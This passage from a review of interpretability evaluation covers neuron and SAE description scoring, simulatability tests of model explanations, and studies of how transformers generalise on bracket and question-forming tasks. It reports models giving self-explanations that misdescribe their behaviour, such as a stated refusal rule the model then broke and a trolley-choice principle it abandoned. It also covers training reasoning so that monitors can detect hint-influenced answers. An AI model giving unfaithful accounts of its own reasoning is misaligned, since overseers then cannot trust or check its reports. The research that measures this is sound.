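These tests don't always give high scores to the same descriptions. Across 600 features, Paulo and colleagues found that simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with fuzzing scores but only 0.44 with detection scores. A faster test they tried, which uses a small model to measure how similar a description is to each snippet, had a correlation of 0.33 with simulation. Some of this difference is expected, since simulation and fuzzing both depend on finding the right word and detection doesn't.

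A correct description can also get a low score because the scoring model is too weak or the wording is ambiguous. Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scoring models gave lower scores. Huang and colleagues point out that "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003, and a scorer that interprets it differently from the writer will make wrong predictions.

### Strong and weak activations

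Most descriptions start from the passages on which a part fires most strongly, because those usually have the clearest theme. Paulo and colleagues compared this approach with describing a feature from a random sample of the passages on which it fired. They tested both kinds of description on 100 snippets on which the feature fired, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 on which it didn't.

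Descriptions based on the strongest passages scored lower overall than those based on a wider sample. They were better at rejecting snippets on which the feature did not fire, but they missed more of the snippets on which it fired weakly. A test that used only the strongest passages would not have shown this, because it would have repeated the bias in how the descriptions were written. However, sampling more widely sometimes leads to descriptions too broad to be informative.

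*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found rules describing 79% of a random sample of SAE features, but only 26% passed a test on held-out data. The rules usually described only the core of what made a feature fire.

One response is to split each neuron into subunits, as *DUNE* (2026) does for a small Gemma model. The subunits have more specific patterns than the whole neuron. One of the original neurons fired on both mathematical notation and everyday prose, even though its description scored 0.93.

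How much these weaker or rarer firings matter depends on what the description is for. If a neuron's weak activations barely affect the output, a description that ignores them may be good enough to explain the output. But it would be a poor basis for a monitor that treats any activity in the neuron as a sign of the described topic.

### Descriptions that change with the dataset

A description also depends on which texts the researcher searched. Someone who looked for that Gemma neuron's strongest activations in mathematics papers would probably describe it as a neuron for mathematical notation. Someone who searched novels would find no notation and would have to describe it some other way. Both descriptions might pass a held-out test, as long as each was tested on passages from the collection it was based on.

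Bolukbasi and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists this result among the reasons researchers moved from neurons to learned features such as those of SAEs.

The dataset also matters for learned features. Paulo and colleagues studied an SAE with about 131,000 features for each layer of Gemma 2 9B. In a 10-million-token sample of web text, 15% of the features never fired, so there were no examples from which to describe them. In text more like the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired. Average scores did not differ significantly between datasets, but individual descriptions may have.

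### Goodfire's study of neurons

In November 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a much more favourable assessment of neurons. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. They argue that neurons can be studied without first training an SAE.

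One of them, Nick Cammarata, had started OpenAI's 2023 project. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published a month before the Goodfire study, Cammarata writes that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by that project's most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's two poles are its positive and negative activations) in another Qwen model have one main job, but acknowledges that this figure depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one job. For instance, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or several.

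Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to run experiments on each neuron and then describe it. The agents had more information than GPT-4 did in 2023, when it saw only a list of passages and activations. The researchers also traced which earlier neurons made a neuron fire and how later ones used its output, and grouped its firings into "modes" according to these connections. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. For example, one neuron that responds to Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

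They evaluated the descriptions with four tests: detection, simulation, input synthesis, and mode classification, which concerns telling a neuron's modes apart.

In detection, a judge model used a description to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the non-firing passages were random text. Random text is easy to tell apart from firing passages, and 95% accuracy doesn't determine how often the judge is right when it predicts firing. Suppose the judge is wrong about 5% of firing passages and 5% of silent ones, and the neuron fires on one passage in 100. Out of 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick 95 and wrongly pick 495, so only 16% of its picks would be right. If nearly all its errors were missed firings instead, nearly all its picks would be right.

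The simulation test improves on the 2023 version because it measures how much the simulation's errors affect the model's predictions. Ablating a neuron makes those predictions worse, and activations simulated from the description undid 73% of the damage that perfect simulation could undo. If perfect simulation could undo only 80% of the total damage, for example, the description would have undone 58% of the total. The result covers only strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues say account for most of a neuron's influence.

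In input synthesis, a model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is strong evidence that the description identifies something that makes the neuron fire, since the text is new and the collection is huge. As with "don't stop", though, it doesn't rule out that other things make it fire too.

### Comparisons with random directions

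Good scores for neurons are more convincing if arbitrary units score worse. Tigges and colleagues therefore include random directions, each an arbitrary mixture of many neurons, in their analysis of modes. If these directions had equally simple roles, the simplicity would not be special to neurons.

Such a comparison is fair only if it treats weak activations the same way for both. In an early study, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, the learned features had an advantage because they switched off weak activations, which removed much of the noise. The study therefore included versions of the comparison without this advantage, and the learned features still scored better than neurons or random directions.

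Paulo and colleagues similarly found that neurons scored only slightly better than the features of an SAE with random weights, but did better when the researchers counted only the most active neurons at each token. Even then, they scored well below trained SAEs. Goodfire probably got better results partly because it focused on strong activations, and partly because it used a newer model and more capable describers. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs often score about as well on transformers with random weights as on trained ones, so even a trained SAE's scores need a baseline.

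Other researchers have questioned how far Goodfire's results extend. The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the results rest on and suggests trying gibberish and malicious prompts. The study also claimed that the model needs few of its neurons at a time. Tigges and colleagues had switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested this claim on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest.

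That post suggests that explaining a large model's answer would take a lot of work even with accurate descriptions of single neurons. It doesn't test the descriptions, so it doesn't contradict Goodfire's scores.

### When a part fires and what it does

A description can predict a neuron's activity perfectly without explaining what the neuron is for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The description "fires on full stops" fits whether the neuron signals later layers to start the next word with a capital letter or helps to count sentences.

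Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons with high-scoring descriptions affected the model's output in the way their descriptions implied. For example, to test a neuron described as responding to years, they could take the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which the model completes correctly, and replace the neuron's activation with its activation on a prompt containing something other than that year. They could then check whether the answer changed accordingly. They found no evidence that the neurons had the causal role their descriptions suggested.

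This counts against using the descriptions to edit a model, but not necessarily against their accuracy. Many neurons may carry information about the year, in which case changing one would do little. Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact.

Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the model's running list of numbers. A neuron always adds the same pattern, multiplied by its activation, and researchers can work out which words the pattern makes more likely. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both when the model is naming the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is naming the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone looking only at the inputs would see two unrelated subjects, and the neuron's automatic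 description did not mention "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

That result and Goodfire's both make neurons look simpler than earlier work suggested, but Goodfire's detection score is about when a neuron fires, while the 1% figure is about what it adds when it fires. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers further support from circuits, reporting that explanations built from neurons had as few parts as those built from SAE features.

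SAE features can have the same mismatch between input and output. EleutherAI found a feature that fired on function words and punctuation with no obvious pattern, but made "she" and "her" more likely to come next. The description "promotes female pronouns" would score low on detection, even though it correctly describes the feature's effect on the output.

Paulo and colleagues test a feature's description by turning the feature up while the model writes, then measuring whether the resulting text makes the description easier for another model to guess. Many features that did badly on tests of when they are active did well on this one. The researchers compare features only at the same strength of intervention, because turning any feature up far enough can make the model repeat a few words, which are easy to describe.

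Choosing neurons by both what makes them fire and what they add to the output can also help in practice. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap used neurons chosen this way to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as using classifiers trained on labelled examples.

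## Does an explanation help someone predict what the model will do?

A description of a neuron predicts activity inside the model. People who rely on a model usually care more about its outputs, such as which loan applications it will reject. An explanation of those decisions should make them easier to predict, and researchers can measure whether it does.

### Accuracy with and without the explanation

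In a typical test of simulatability, a person or a second language model sees some of the model's past answers and predicts its answers to held-out inputs. The predictor then repeats the task with explanations added. The test scores the explanations only by how much they improve the predictions.

Suppose a credit officer predicts 70% of the loan model's decisions correctly without explanations and 79% with them. She has gained nine percentage points out of a possible 30. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express this as a normalised gain:

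normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Here the score is 0.09/0.30, or 0.3. A score of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative score means they misled the predictor. The score becomes unstable when the predictor is already accurate without explanations. If the officer had started at 95%, a one-point change, which could easily be luck, would move the score by 0.2.

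### Students predicting two classifiers

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 undergraduates on two small neural networks. One network judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The study compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME, which gives weights to a few words or fields.
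- Anchor, which gives a rule that almost guarantees the same prediction whenever it applies.
- A prototype method, which shows the most similar example the model has learned from.
- A decision boundary method, which shows small edits that would reverse the prediction.
- A combination of the other four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its output on new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw the network's prediction for one input and predicted its output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

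A student could do well at predicting a network's outputs without understanding the network. If a network that classifies film reviews is right 90% of the time, a student who judges the reviews correctly will predict its output about 90% of the time. Hase and Bansal therefore chose equal numbers of cases that the network got right and wrong, so that a student who always gave the true answer would score 50%.

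Few of the explanations clearly helped. LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11.3 points from an average of 70.7%, a normalised gain of 0.38. The prototype method raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.5 points from 63.1%, a gain of 0.26. These two results are tentative, because Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons and about one would look significant by chance even if no explanation helped. The margins of error were roughly 8 to 13 points, so the study could also have missed useful effects.

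In one failure, the network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. In the altered review, "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words changed. Anchor's rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it did not help students predict that the network would rate the altered review negative.

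The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's prediction. They gave the combined explanations some of the highest ratings, although these explanations didn't clearly improve the students' own predictions. Across all the methods, students showed no sign of predicting better after explanations they had rated highly.

### Explanations that give away the answer

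Hase and Bansal kept the explained examples separate from the test cases. Without that separation, an explanation can reveal the answer. For example, if a question asks what marathon runners might suffer from, an explanation ending "you are likely to be exhausted" reveals the answer "exhaustion".

Explanations often leak the answer, even when people write them. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, trained a predictor to guess answers from explanations alone, without the question. It succeeded for about 85% of human explanations in one dataset and 97% in another. This leakage makes a high score hard to interpret, but the researchers don't regard it as a fault in an explanation, since a good explanation often implies its conclusion.

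Their adjusted score is the average improvement in accuracy for explanations that leak and the average for those that don't, weighted equally. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak, and accuracy rises by 25 points on those and by 5 points on the other 20. The average improvement across all 100 is 21 points, but the adjusted score is 15. The adjustment is only partial, because the leaking explanations still get half the weight.

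A simpler solution is to test the predictor on inputs that were not explained. *ConSim* (2025) describes a version of the test in which the predictor is a language model. The predictor receives explanations beforehand, but none with the test cases.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

An explanation in ordinary language often implies how the model will answer other questions. If a model outputs the explanation that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it correctly answers that they can't, its explanation was misleading about how it answers such questions.

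*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for counterfactual simulatability, which is whether a model's explanation of one answer helps people predict its answers to related questions. In one example, GPT-4 said it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. But when asked whether it would be hard to find pork belly there, it said no, although its explanation implied yes.

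For each explanation of a model's yes-or-no answer, language models wrote ten related questions. People then judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. Precision, the share of implied answers that matched the model's actual answers, was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4.

Those figures don't show how much the explanations helped, because Chen and colleagues didn't measure predictions made without them. A person who knew the facts might have predicted GPT-4's answers just as well without an explanation. Precision also leaves out questions that the explanation doesn't settle, so an explanation that settles very few can still score highly. To detect this, the researchers also measured generality, which rises with the variety of questions an explanation settles.

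Precision was almost unrelated to how convincing people found the explanations. When people rated four explanations of the same question for factual correctness and logical coherence, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.01 with precision. The raters' correlation with each other was 0.39, so they were not rating at random. The precision scores are also noisy because each is based on at most ten questions, and this could hide a modest relationship.

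A weak relationship makes sense because the raters judged whether an explanation was a good argument for its answer, whereas precision depends on whether the model uses the same argument when the question changes. The argument about pork in Morocco is quite a good one, but nobody can tell by reading it whether the model will use it on other questions. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that training models to give explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more predictive.

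### Newer models explaining their own answers

Mayne and colleagues ran a much larger test that included the missing comparison. It covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each model gave a yes-or-no style answer to one case and explained it. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a similar case, with and without seeing the explanation.

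Altering a case can make it unrealistic. For instance, a patient's record with one detail changed may describe a patient who could not exist. For most subjects, Mayne and colleagues instead took both cases from the same real dataset and allowed them to differ in at most two features.

Explanations from all 18 models helped, raising prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, a normalised gain of 0.11 to 0.37. The average normalised gain ranged from 0.06 on moral dilemmas to 0.43 on diabetes. A perfect score was not possible, partly because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, an open model, even a predictor who knew its most likely answer to every question would reach an estimated normalised gain of only 0.78, compared with the 0.36 achieved with its explanations.

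For about 5% to 15% of explanations, all five predictors wrongly predicted what the model would do. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

An explanation might also help just by saying something sensible about heart disease, even if it doesn't describe the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Across five families of models, the normalised gain was 0.30 to 0.36 with a model's own explanations and 0.28 to 0.33 with the replacements. The model's own explanations were better in every family. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack,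 but the replacements provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

People may benefit less than these automated predictors. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of 0.05, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction after reading a persuasive but irrelevant detail. For example, one decided that the model would call police work dangerous because its explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs.

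On the full set of questions, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language-model predictor by about 30 points and that of a stronger one by about 15. These predictors could decline to guess, so part of their improvement may come from guessing more often. Accuracy also depended on the type of question. Without explanations, people predicted 82% of answers correctly when the alteration was a change such as "all" to "some", but 36% when it reversed an assumption behind the question. Hong and Roth therefore recommend treating the choice of questions as part of the test. A study that reports only one type could easily mislead readers.

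### Information about the task or about the model

Some kinds of explanation also help much more than others. In a second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked three small open models questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table gives the percentage-point improvement in how often it predicted the exact answer.

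| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before answering | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, from an attribution method | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Justification written after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential word, from the same attribution method | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but much of it was about the passage. One question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the model noted in its reasoning that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. GPT-5 mini then correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. Any careful reader of the passage could have given the same help. When Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' responses, accuracy still rose by an average of 18.2 points,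 about three-quarters of the improvement for Llama itself.

A predictor can also do well by solving the task and ignoring the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict another model's answers on classification tasks, such as identifying someone's profession from a biography. On several datasets, the predictors scored above 70% when given only the task and the names of the classes.

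The test cases were split evenly between right and wrong answers, so a predictor that always gave the true answer would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, it had to match at least 40% of the other model's mistakes. Balancing the cases, as Hase and Bansal did with students, is therefore not enough when the predictor tends to make the same mistakes as the model it is predicting.

Adding explanations changed the predictions very little. One method associated "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", and another showed words that counted against "dentist", such as "scholarship" and "professor". Both methods had the same average score, 0.712, on a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. Explanations helped more on hard tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance.

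Researchers can stop the predictor from solving the task directly by replacing class names with labels such as "Class 0". The predictor then has to learn what each label means from the examples and explanations. But this rewards another kind of leakage, where explanations reveal what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues devised a dummy explanation that revealed only which class each label stood for, and it beat every genuine concept-based method. They recommend including such a dummy in any test with hidden labels. They also recommend using more cases where the model is wrong and tasks that the predictor can't easily solve. Their predictors were fairly small models that didn't reason before answering, so stronger ones might make better use of explanations.

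Almost all of this evidence comes from questions with short answers. A model that writes summaries is harder to test. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that the explanation "the summary should include the key event" lets a reader predict that a summary will mention the event, but not how it will be worded. Chen and colleagues suggest asking predictors to pick out the model's real output from among fakes, some of which contradict the explanation.

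### Training explanations to be predictive

Developers can also train a model to give explanations that score well. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write rules for how it handles different kinds of sensitive request. At first the rules were often wrong. For example, the model wrote that it would refuse to produce discriminatory material, then complied with a request to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. Training rewarded it for writing rules that matched its responses.

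Simple versions of this training often led the model to claim that it followed the rule "be safe" in every situation. Almost any response can be said to fit that rule, so it doesn't help predict what the model will do. Pres and colleagues therefore asked for rules that stated what the model would refuse, what it would provide and under what conditions. They also had judges with conflicting ethical outlooks assess whether each response followed the rule, since such judges would tend to disagree about a vague one. The training requests had to include some that the model refused and some that it answered, because otherwise a vague rule could do as well as a precise one.

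The judges were copies of Llama, so the rules might have worked only for readers that interpreted them as Llama does. For the final test, the researchers used a different predictor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 400 new requests close to the line between harmless and harmful. The original rules made Gemini's predictions slightly worse, with a normalised gain of −0.09. The trained rules removed most of the errors, raising the gain to 0.81.

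Training can also raise a score by making the model itself easier to predict. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded the open model gpt-oss-120b for reasoning that helped another model predict its answers to related questions. They kept only questions on which the two models disagreed, so the predictor couldn't succeed by giving its own answer. They also ran a second predictor that saw the model's original answer but not its reasoning.

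Predictions improved by about two points. On two of the four datasets, the second predictor also improved, which shows that the gain came from changes in the model's answers and not from better reasoning. Without that comparison, the researchers would have credited the gain to the explanations.

The same kind of training worked much better for a narrower purpose. Hase and Potts added hints to questions, such as a user's opinion, and rewarded the model when its reasoning showed that a hint had changed its answer. On one dataset, the share of influenced answers that a monitor could identify from the reasoning rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. One response after training included the sentence "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." But Hase and Potts saw no transfer between training on hints and training on ordinary related questions, so explanations that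 become predictive in one setting may not be predictive in another.

### Useful summaries and internal processes

An explanation that passes a well-controlled test is a useful summary of what the model does, but it may still misdescribe how the model does it. The replacement explanations in Mayne and colleagues' experiment came from models that had no access to the internals of the model being predicted, yet they were nearly as useful as that model's own explanations. So explanations can evidently be that useful for prediction without reporting the model's internal process.

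Even a perfectly accurate summary of a model's behaviour can omit the process that produces it. Pres and colleagues trained a model to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own bias, and rewarded it for correctly stating some of the biases. On ten coins held out from the reward training, its stated biases accounted for 64% of the variation in how often it produced heads. The statement "this coin lands heads 70% of the time" helps someone predict the model's flips well, but it doesn't describe how the model generates them.

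A faithful explanation can also fail the test. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model's full list of weights, which describes the model completely but is useless to a person trying to predict its next answer. In a milder case from Hong and Roth's table, one attribution method helped a great deal when it reported whole sentences but hardly at all when it reported single words. A low score may therefore mean that the explanation is in a form the predictor can't use, even if it is accurate.

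## Can an explanation predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

Most tests of simulatability use questions similar to ones the model has already answered and explained. A model in use also receives inputs unlike any that researchers have examined. A wrong explanation can do the most harm on these inputs, because nobody has checked how the model behaves on them.

### New examples, new kinds of input and new models

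The easiest test of the bank analyst's claim about postcodes uses a random sample of the applications she already has, but an explanation based on income could pass it too. A harder test uses a different kind of input, such as applications from a city where rich and poor share postcodes, so at least one of the two explanations has to fail.

She could also predict that if the bank retrains its model on the same records with a different random seed, the new model will use postcodes too. This tests the broader claim that records like these lead models to use postcodes. Her explanation of the original model could be correct even if this prediction fails.

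Researchers rarely test explanations on new models. Biderman, Khan and colleagues point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) that most work on circuits studies a single model, often at a single point in its training. When someone finds a circuit in GPT-2 small, we usually don't know whether the next larger GPT-2 has it, or whether GPT-2 small would still have it if it were trained with a different random seed.

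Lee and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs cannot distinguish between two explanations of a neuron. Suppose that in the text used to train a translation model, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron is active whenever the model translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine "el". The neuron might represent doctors, which would mean the model is choosing a gender based on profession, or it might represent men, which would not be a sign of bias. A sentence about a female doctor can distinguish between these explanations, but more sentences like those in the training text cannot, even if the neuron is ablated on them.

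### Predicting a result or fitting it afterwards

A test is also more convincing if the analyst writes down her prediction before seeing the results. Biderman and colleagues give the example of Charles Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid with its nectar at the end of a spur nearly 30 cm long. Darwin predicted that Madagascar had a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later.

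Philosophers disagree about why such predictions are impressive. They say a theory accommodates a fact if someone built it to fit that fact, and predicts the fact otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century, when William Whewell argued that a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later argued that people who propose a theory in advance usually have other reasons to believe it, and that those reasons, not the timing, make it credible.

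The best-known modern defence of prediction comes from Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, and later papers. Suppose one person watches 99 coin tosses, lists the results and predicts heads for the next toss. Another person predicts all 100 results in advance, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person's prediction for the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so even if just one person in a billion had a reliable way of predicting coin tosses, such a method would be a far likelier explanation of the second person's success than luck.

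The philosopher John Worrall argues in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that it matters whether the theorist needed the data to fill in an adjustable part of the theory, and that whether the theory or the data came first doesn't matter in itself. Deborah Mayo points out that fitting a claim to data can be harmless. If a teacher calculates a class's average score from the students' scores, the answer fits the data by construction and is certainly right.

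Mayo asks instead how likely a claim would be to pass the test if it were false. Searching through many possible claims makes it more likely that a false one will pass. Suppose the analyst checks 40 irrelevant fields on the loan form for a link with refusals, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the false alarms are independent, she has an 87% chance of finding at least one link. If she tests only one irrelevant field, chosen in advance, her chance of a false alarm is 5%.

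Interpretability researchers have many choices in how they run an analysis. Mahale's study of a single task used 15,840 defensible combinations of settings for finding a circuit. Committing to a prediction in advance stops researchers from picking whichever combination fits best. That is a good reason to do it even if Mill was right that timing itself doesn't affect how well evidence supports a hypothesis. An explanation still gets some support from evidence it was fitted to afterwards, and *State of the field*, a review of the debate, notes that most defenders of prediction now accept this.

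### Two rules for the same brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested whether looking inside a model reveals how it will treat a new kind of input. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets true or false. Two rules fitted the training labels equally well:

- **Equal count:** a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening brackets.
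- **Nested:** a string is true if it has equal numbers of each and, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

| String | Equal count | Nested | Where the models met strings like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | True | True | Training |
| ((() | False | False | Training |
|)( | True | False | Only in the final test |

In the last string, the third bracket has no opening bracket to match. The training data contained no strings like this, so a model could get every familiar string right with either rule.

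The models had one to three layers and differed in training settings and random seeds. Each labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. Li and colleagues then gave each model 1,000 unfamiliar strings that a model following the equal-count rule would accept and a model following the nested rule would reject.

Sixty-six models accepted every unfamiliar string. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of them, though only three of those rejected them all. Another 18, all one-layer models, accepted any unfamiliar string that began with an opening bracket. They could not have reached 99% accuracy on familiar strings this way, so they must have used this shortcut only on unfamiliar ones. Checking their answers to familiar strings could not have revealed it.

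### Predicting the rule from attention

The models give their answer at a marker that ends the string, so Li and colleagues looked at which brackets each attention head attended to from there. They call a position a violation if the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones by that point. In "())(", only the third position is a violation.

Some heads gave every violation more attention than every other position, or gave every violation less attention. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. A model that only compares totals doesn't need to locate the violations, so a hierarchical head suggests that the model follows the nested rule.

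A hierarchical head was a good sign that a model would reject most of the unfamiliar strings. One-layer models had no hierarchical heads. Among the 180 larger models, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings. However, about a third of the models that rejected more than half had no hierarchical head.

The researchers also tested predictions on held-out models. In one test, they based the predictions on 150 randomly chosen models and checked them on the other 120. In another, they held out every model with a particular combination of depth and weight decay (a training setting that discourages large weights). The table gives the chance that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen nested-rule model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so guessing would score 0.5.

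| Basis for the prediction | Random held-out models | Held-out combination of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Knowing a model's settings helped more than examining its attention patterns in predicting its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, as long as the researchers had other models with the same settings to compare. When the combination of settings was new, knowing them was almost no help, but the attention patterns were still useful.

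The five attention statistics predicted slightly better than the hierarchical heads, although they involve no idea about nesting. They include the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. This result is a difficulty for the interpretation. But a researcher can use the statistics only after fitting them to many models whose behaviour on unfamiliar strings is known, whereas the idea about violations suggests what to look for in a single model.

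### Models that form questions

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues studied 79 larger transformers that turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the correct output is "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb (a helper verb such as "does") or the auxiliary of the main clause. These are the same word in every familiar sentence.

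For the sentence "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main one gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" The researchers looked for attention heads in the first three layers that put more than a fifth of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. They found at least one such head in 59 of the 79 models.

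Of the models with such a head, 76% mostly used the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reported figures imply that about 53 of all 79 models did so. Predicting the main-clause rule for every model would therefore have been right 67% of the time, and predicting it only for models with the head would have been right 72% of the time. The link held after changes to both cutoffs, so it did not result from choosing them to fit the data.

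### A pattern that suppressed the rule it predicted

The bracket models had two main types of hierarchical head. Violation-detecting heads consistently attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads attend to violations only if the string ends with too many closing brackets, and attend to the other positions if it doesn't. Of the models with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type. Both types were associated with the nested rule.

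To test whether the heads helped carry out the nested rule, Li and colleagues ablated the attention patterns by making every head spread its attention evenly. Models with violation-detecting heads then rejected fewer of the unfamiliar strings, as expected if those heads supported the rule, but models with sign-matching heads rejected more. The sign-matching pattern was therefore interfering with the nested rule, even though its presence indicated the rule. Ablating one head at a time gave the same result with smaller effects.

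Similarly, fever is a good sign of infection, but it also helps the body fight the infection, so suppressing it does not cure the patient. A head can separate violations from other positions only if the model has computed where the violations are, so the pattern is evidence that the model has this information, whatever effect the head has. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are either a side effect of learning the nested rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

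The result also depends on which strings the researchers used to classify the heads. The suppression appeared when they used unfamiliar strings. When they used familiar ones, as anyone making a prediction would have to, ablation tended to reduce rejections for both types. One reason may be that a quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings attended to violations on unfamiliar ones. The experiment clearly shows that a pattern can accompany a rule that it suppresses, but it is less clear that the heads used for the predictions were the ones suppressing the rule.

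Ablating the heads lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often changed accuracy on unfamiliar strings substantially. The two effects had a correlation of just 0.24 across models, so someone who tested only familiar strings would have learned little about what the heads did on unfamiliar ones. The correlation may be low partly because accuracy on familiar strings changed so little in any model.

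Li and colleagues suspect that the models have backup circuits, which make up for the loss on familiar strings but are unreliable on unfamiliar ones. But in the question-forming models, ablating the heads changed accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so the researchers describe the suppression in the bracket models as proof that such cases exist, not as a general pattern.

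### When a causal mechanism predicts well

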